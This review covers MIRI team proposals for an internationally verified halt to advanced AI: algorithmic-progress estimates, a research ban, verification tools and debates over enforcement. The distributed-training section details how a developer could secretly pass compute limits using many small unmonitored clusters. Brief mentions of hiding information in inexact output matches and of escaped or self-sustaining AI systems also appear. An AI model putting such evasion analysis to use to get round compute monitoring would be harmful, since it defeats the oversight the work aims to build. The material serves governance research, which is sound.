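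Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation.

The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing the research it prohibits outright. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

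Limits on chips alone would not be enough. In a follow-up post, the team cited early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations had needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

The draft does not define the forbidden research precisely. One sympathetic reader took this part to mean that a committee would decide what counts as research towards human-level AI and ban that research. A member of the team replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details. Without those details, it is hard to judge how much ordinary computer science the ban would stop, or whether inspectors could recognise a violation. The team returned to the problem in 2026.

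### The 60-fold estimate

A month after the report came out, Scher published evidence that the estimate of threefold a year might be much too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concerns how much less computation later developers need to match an existing model. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much the best models would improve through better methods if computation stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, and it may also be faster because developers can train on a stronger model's output and already know that the goal is reachable.

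For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher took estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a given score, he picked each model that had reached it with less computation than any earlier one, then fitted a line through those models to see how fast the minimum was falling. He repeated this for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, and averaged the slopes.

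The result depends heavily on the choice of average. The weighted mean was 1.76 powers of ten a year, or about 57-fold, the figure in the title, while the median was 16-fold. Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving less weight to low scores, because early models were missing, and to the highest scores, because they had only a few months of data.

Some of the individual results are implausible. For example, the computation needed to reach a score of 45 seemed to fall almost 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 with much less computation and came out only about a week later, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A comparison of two models from the Qwen team is more convincing. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one and beat it with about a tenth of the computation, which is close to the trend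 of 60-fold a year.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold from the mean and 16-fold from the median, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the method unreliable because the results ranged so widely and depended on choices that should have mattered little. He also thought it exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because newer "reasoning" models do more computation when people use them, which the training figures leave out. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

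Scher's own best guess was 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. His forecast turned out to be close to Shah's. For the cheapest model that would match a certain DeepSeek model a year later, Scher predicted a 20-fold saving and Shah about 13-fold.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, or about three- to fourfold progress a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several-fold to perhaps tenfold or more, and changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suggested that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

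Scher left the implications for governance out of his post, but the effect of each rate on a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is easy to calculate.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10²⁴ run would match after one year | Time to match a 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years |

The lower threshold would weaken just as quickly. If training efficiency improved 20-fold a year, then after two years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, would produce a model that matches DeepSeek-R1.

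These figures assume that research continues as before, which the agreement is supposed to prevent. They also cover only catching up with existing models, so they can't show when a permitted run would produce something more dangerous than any of them. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, gives some reason to expect slower progress under a cap. It attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, to innovations that help more as runs get larger. But Scher's estimate also includes gains from later phases and from copying stronger models, and the existing frontier models could still be copied. Even at a tenth of the 20-fold rate, the limits would have to be lowered regularly, so the agreement depends heavily on its research ban, which was its least developed part.

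### The case against the agreement

Many readers doubted that the United States and China would ever sign. Scher and colleagues replied that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They added that governments could start with the less demanding stages. Abecassis developed the reply in MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Churchill, a fervent anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

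Abecassis admitted that someone could reasonably object that the threat from ASI isn't clear, external or possible to defeat, but he expected the threat to become clearer. This is the weakest of the replies, because it assumes the shared view of the danger that it needs to explain. The alliances he listed faced enemies with armies, and none lasted more than about ten years, whereas the halt might have to last for decades. In the future he found plausible, only one of the two powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, while the other merely has enough doubt to hesitate.

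Scher and colleagues argued against waiting to pause until AI becomes more dangerous, because nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one. Once it exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and there would be more chips to find. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it also raises a problem for the draft, which lets people go on using existing models. As of August 2025, they thought those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much. Scher has since written that nobody can set an upper limit on what current models could do if people spent years learning to use them well. He thinks it plausible that they could automate almost all of today's AI research. If so, a ban on large training runs may no longer be enough by itself.

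Others would keep the pause short and have AI do the alignment research. The authors replied, much as Barnett and Gillen had argued in 2024, that such systems might be either too weak to solve the problem or too dangerous to rely on. A critic who preferred a slow, supervised build-up of AI thought that researchers could get useful safety work from systems they could still control. The critic said that alignment research needs time but also benefits from experiments on more capable models, which the ban would prevent. Agreements of this kind had often broken down in war games the critic took part in. Another commenter answered that safety researchers could apply for exceptions. The draft allows these for safety evaluations, among other things, but the council's members could veto them.

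An agreement that monitors data centres and tracks researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accepted this but thought the present course was worse, because a private company might build ASI and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison assumes an ASI that obeys its owners, and they think developers are not on track to build one. They also proposed safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency. These would do little for countries outside the council, which would have to accept rules that the United States and China could change without them.

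On LessWrong, Eva B introduced a paper with a rival proposal, in which middle powers could form a binding agreement to prevent ASI without the superpowers' cooperation at first. This would spread authority more widely, but the countries with the most advanced AI projects would initially be outside the agreement.

In the week after the report came out, MIRI published posts on countries that cheat on the agreement and countries that never join it. In the post on cheating, the team argued that large projects are hard to hide and that frightened governments would accept very intrusive inspections. The team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though the number would shrink as chips wore out. That range is too wide to be reassuring. At the speed the team assumed for 16 chips, 10,000 hidden chips working together would need about 19 months to match the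 largest runs of 2025, and 500,000 would need less than two weeks. A cheat would still have to gather the chips in one place or train across several sites, an approach the team studied in 2026.

Robi Rahman wrote the reply about countries that stay outside the agreement. Members would refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would forbid their own citizens to help with banned research abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power. If these measures failed, members could sabotage an outside country's AI project. Rahman acknowledged problems, including that researchers might move to countries without a ban. He thought that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but that a country with few chips would need many years to do so. Scher's estimate a month later made that timeline less certain.

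## Testing the proposal and arguing for it in public, 2026

The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because so few chips would take years to train a banned model. In 2026 Robi Rahman worked out what someone could do by linking many such clusters over the internet. His paper was one of six from the Technical Governance Team at a July workshop in Seoul, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and Barnett each wrote one of the others alone.

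### Training across many small sites

In DiLoCo, a newer family of training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps before the sites average their changes, instead of exchanging corrections at every step. In theory, this cuts the bandwidth they need by a factor of thousands. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate how large a model a well-funded developer could secretly train this way. He assumed that each site had 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection, and that training could take about two years.

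Training runs longer than about four and a half months make little sense today, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake them. A halt would slow progress, so long runs would become worthwhile.

The simulator discounts the work done by the chips twice:

C_quality = C × η × χ

Here C is the total number of operations, and η is the fraction left after the losses from working at separate sites. In the runs Rahman reported, η was between about 0.15 and 0.8, and the losses came mostly from copies of the model drifting apart between updates. The second discount, χ, reflects the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal. C_quality is the size of an ordinary training run that would produce an equally good model.

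| Threshold passed | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The European and Californian laws attach duties to large training runs but do not ban them. The first row is a problem for the draft agreement because a single site could reach about four-fifths of the banned total in two years, so adding a second would be enough to pass it. In the last row, the finished model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size, which makes that row less alarming than it looks.

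An evader could probably find the chips for the smaller runs. The 34-site run needs about 540 H100-equivalents, and the team had guessed that at least 10,000 would escape monitoring. The largest run needs about 75,000.

The estimates for the large runs are also the least certain. The biggest published DiLoCo run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft's limit. Rahman extrapolated most of his efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands, though the two-site result needs much less extrapolation. He also assumed that the evader would have enough fresh training data and that no site would report late. He wrote that a six-month run could still pass the thresholds, but on his figures that would take at least four times as much hardware.

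The team changed the agreement because of this work. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), evidently by Rahman, announced that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limits the size of the model each unregistered site can hold. The April post estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret training run and require five times as many sites. The May paper also gave five times as many sites, but put the cost increase at about 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The post also said that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and was therefore very unlikely to stay hidden, whereas the largest example in the paper has fewer than 5,000. The two-site example is already within the memory limit, so the amendment would not prevent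 it.

Rahman rejected caps on internet speed because they would burden everyone else too much, and thought monitoring internet traffic would be too easy to evade. He recommended a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, the memory limit and short-notice inspections. He rated none of these above "medium" against a state, but thought that together they would make secret training detectable again. Manufacturers would have to build the location checks into new chips, and most existing chips would lack them.

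This combination seems much more promising against the large runs. Thousands of sites need a large workforce, and any worker might talk, but a handful of trusted people could run two sites. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a separate review of eight enforcement proposals, raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Rahman's results suggest that the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may be below that point.

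### Checking what researchers do

The draft did not work out how to enforce its ban on research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) looked for ways to enforce such a ban, but did not address which research governments should ban. He narrowed a larger set of ideas to 28 and ranked them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

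AI research leaves little physical evidence. Barnett had estimated in 2025 that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knew of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guessed that total research effort would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but called the figure speculative.

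He had the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards and add asylum for informants' families. International inspectors could also search suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. The team's own draft would let the United States or China block such an inspection.

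He preferred software that reads the code of companies that have declared themselves and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors would rarely see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the software had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also review the code for training runs on monitored clusters for unpublished methods, which would stop a secret research group from using those clusters to scale up its discoveries. The group might still use hidden chips, and Rahman's results make that a more serious possibility.

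Scher considered secret data centres the hardest problem and expected AI to make it worse. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, and colleagues may notice when an expert disappears. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips. He also warned that governments could use some of these powers for surveillance or political repression. He ended undecided about how easy verification would be, which is reasonable, since he had listed the methods without estimating how often each would catch a violator.

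Rahman's paper assumes that the ban would only partly succeed, with methods still improving by 50 per cent a year under the agreement. He made this assumption after corresponding with the people who drafted it. Over ten years, that rate compounds to a 58-fold gain, so a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. A halt that lasted decades would therefore have to keep lowering its limits even if the ban worked about as well as its drafters expect.

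The team's three remaining workshop papers are about known chips. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that recognises training from signs such as power and memory use, without reading the data. Naci Cankaya, who won the workshop's best paper award, showed that auditors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the operator arranged its hardware and software. Approximate matches would leave room to hide information in the differences. Cankaya and four co-authors also designed a device that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a facility.

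Fellows and trainees did some of the team's other work that year. In June, MIRI published a fellowship project on using chips' sealed-off environments for monitoring. In July, it published a project from SPAR, a research mentoring programme, on limiting the connections between chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart had favoured for the near term. A question-and-answer introduction to compute verification followed in September.

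### How long governments can wait

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) described 15 ways governments could end up unable to restrain AI by the time they want to, and rated how hard each would be to undo.

He thought five would be almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new approach to AI that needs far less computation, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive on its own. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them and society's growing dependence on AI. The four he considered reversible include lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. On this account, much of the political resistance usually raised as an objection to a halt can change, but most of the technical developments that happen in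 the meantime can't be undone.

Dangerous models matter so much in this argument because they are far easier to run than to train. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

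Models also perform better when they do more computation on each problem, so a model could become dangerous after training without exceeding any training limit. Barnett answered that if this takes a lot of computation, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. One of the team's fellows examined the same trend in an August project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

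Barnett counted a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful one. He did not think existing models met this definition, so his plan lets people keep using them. But Scher thought existing models could plausibly automate most of today's AI research, which suggests that they might meet it.

Barnett wanted governments to track chips and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He also wanted them to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, fund monitoring technology, make developers report what their models can do, and start exchanging information between Washington and Beijing. These measures stop short of a halt, and he considered their costs relatively small. His argument for acting early, also made for the draft agreement, is that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. It doesn't show how large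 a cost governments should accept to keep a halt possible.

### Whether a disaster would change minds

Some people in AI governance expect a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but persuades governments to act. In August the team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which lists eight conditions for one to succeed. The incident must be likely and must happen while prevention is still possible. It must be shocking, sudden and well outside what people expected. People must blame AI, rightly or wrongly, and must turn against further development instead of asking for more AI as protection. Finally, somebody must have a suitable policy ready. The team graded each kind of incident as a pass, uncertain or a fail on every condition except the last, which depends little on the incident.

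The team thought a pandemic caused with AI's help was plausible, and it would be sudden and shocking. But scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI had helped design a pathogen would be even harder. Governments would also want to use AI in their response. A severe pandemic could make matters worse by absorbing their attention while AI development continued.

The military cases looked weak. Armies have adopted AI for command and targeting gradually and largely in secret, and commanders who find it useful want more. Security officials could easily treat better drone software as an opportunity, though it might alarm them. Footage of armed robots suppressing a crowd would shock people more, but the public has had years to get used to military robots and might blame the police or the manufacturer instead of AI developers.

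Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure did better. They have already happened without AI, and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States. Investigators can sometimes recognise AI's involvement from the speed of an attack. However, people expect cyberattacks, and companies can answer that defenders need better AI too. The team thought this answer might stop persuading people if the disruption became intolerable.

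The team concluded that a warning shot that produces an adequate response may well never come, and that nobody should wait for one. One condition, that the incident turn people against AI development, was hard to meet in every case they examined, and public anger is hard to predict. Their past examples, such as COVID-19, are mostly of failed responses, and the framework would be more convincing if it also explained disasters that did change policy. They left job losses and escaped AI systems for later work, though these seem more likely to turn people against AI itself.

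*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive, so any warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. Another post, *Warning shots*, is more hopeful and says that political will can grow without a disaster. In its writer's experience, concern about AI has spread very fast since the start of 2026, and job losses could add to it.

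### Advocacy and the political response

In July, Scher made the team's case to a wider audience in a MIRI podcast, *International Coordination and the AI Off-Switch with Aaron Scher* (2026). He discussed the risks of AI, how it compares with other technologies, the obstacles to governing it, and how countries could verify an agreement. He also gave career advice to people entering the field.

By mid-September, Barnett had posted a short statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username peterbarnett, urging people in AI safety to work towards stopping the escalation of AI capabilities. He thought they had been unwilling to say "This AI situation is disgustingly dangerous, and we need to stop", largely because they deferred to high-status people who avoided positions that seemed extreme. He wrote that they did not need a full plan yet because the first task was to get out of imminent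 danger. He predicted that they would later wish they had changed course sooner. Two years earlier, he had worried that careless advocacy would make the field look crazy.

One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against transformative AI arriving soon. Another replied that slowing down would be worthwhile even if such AI arrived in 2035, unless the risk was negligible. The first reader thought it was, and put the chance of human extinction by then at about one in ten million. A third complained that insiders who spread this message are often vague about the problem and the remedy. Barnett's statement is open to that complaint because it doesn't specify who should stop what, although his papers do. A fourth reader thought controlling AI was no longer realistic and people should look for ways to cooperate with it.

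*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort towards restraint, but argues that advocates should admit the uncertainties and costs. It argues that these could count against the forms of restraint actually available, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

When the team published its draft agreement in November 2025, it acknowledged that governments lacked the will to adopt it. Calls for an international agreement continued in 2026. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also supports global governance of AI, though that is a much weaker demand than a halt. The Trump administration, however, had told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international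 control and global governance of AI. The team's agreement cannot begin without the United States, so that position matters more to its prospects than Guterres's support.
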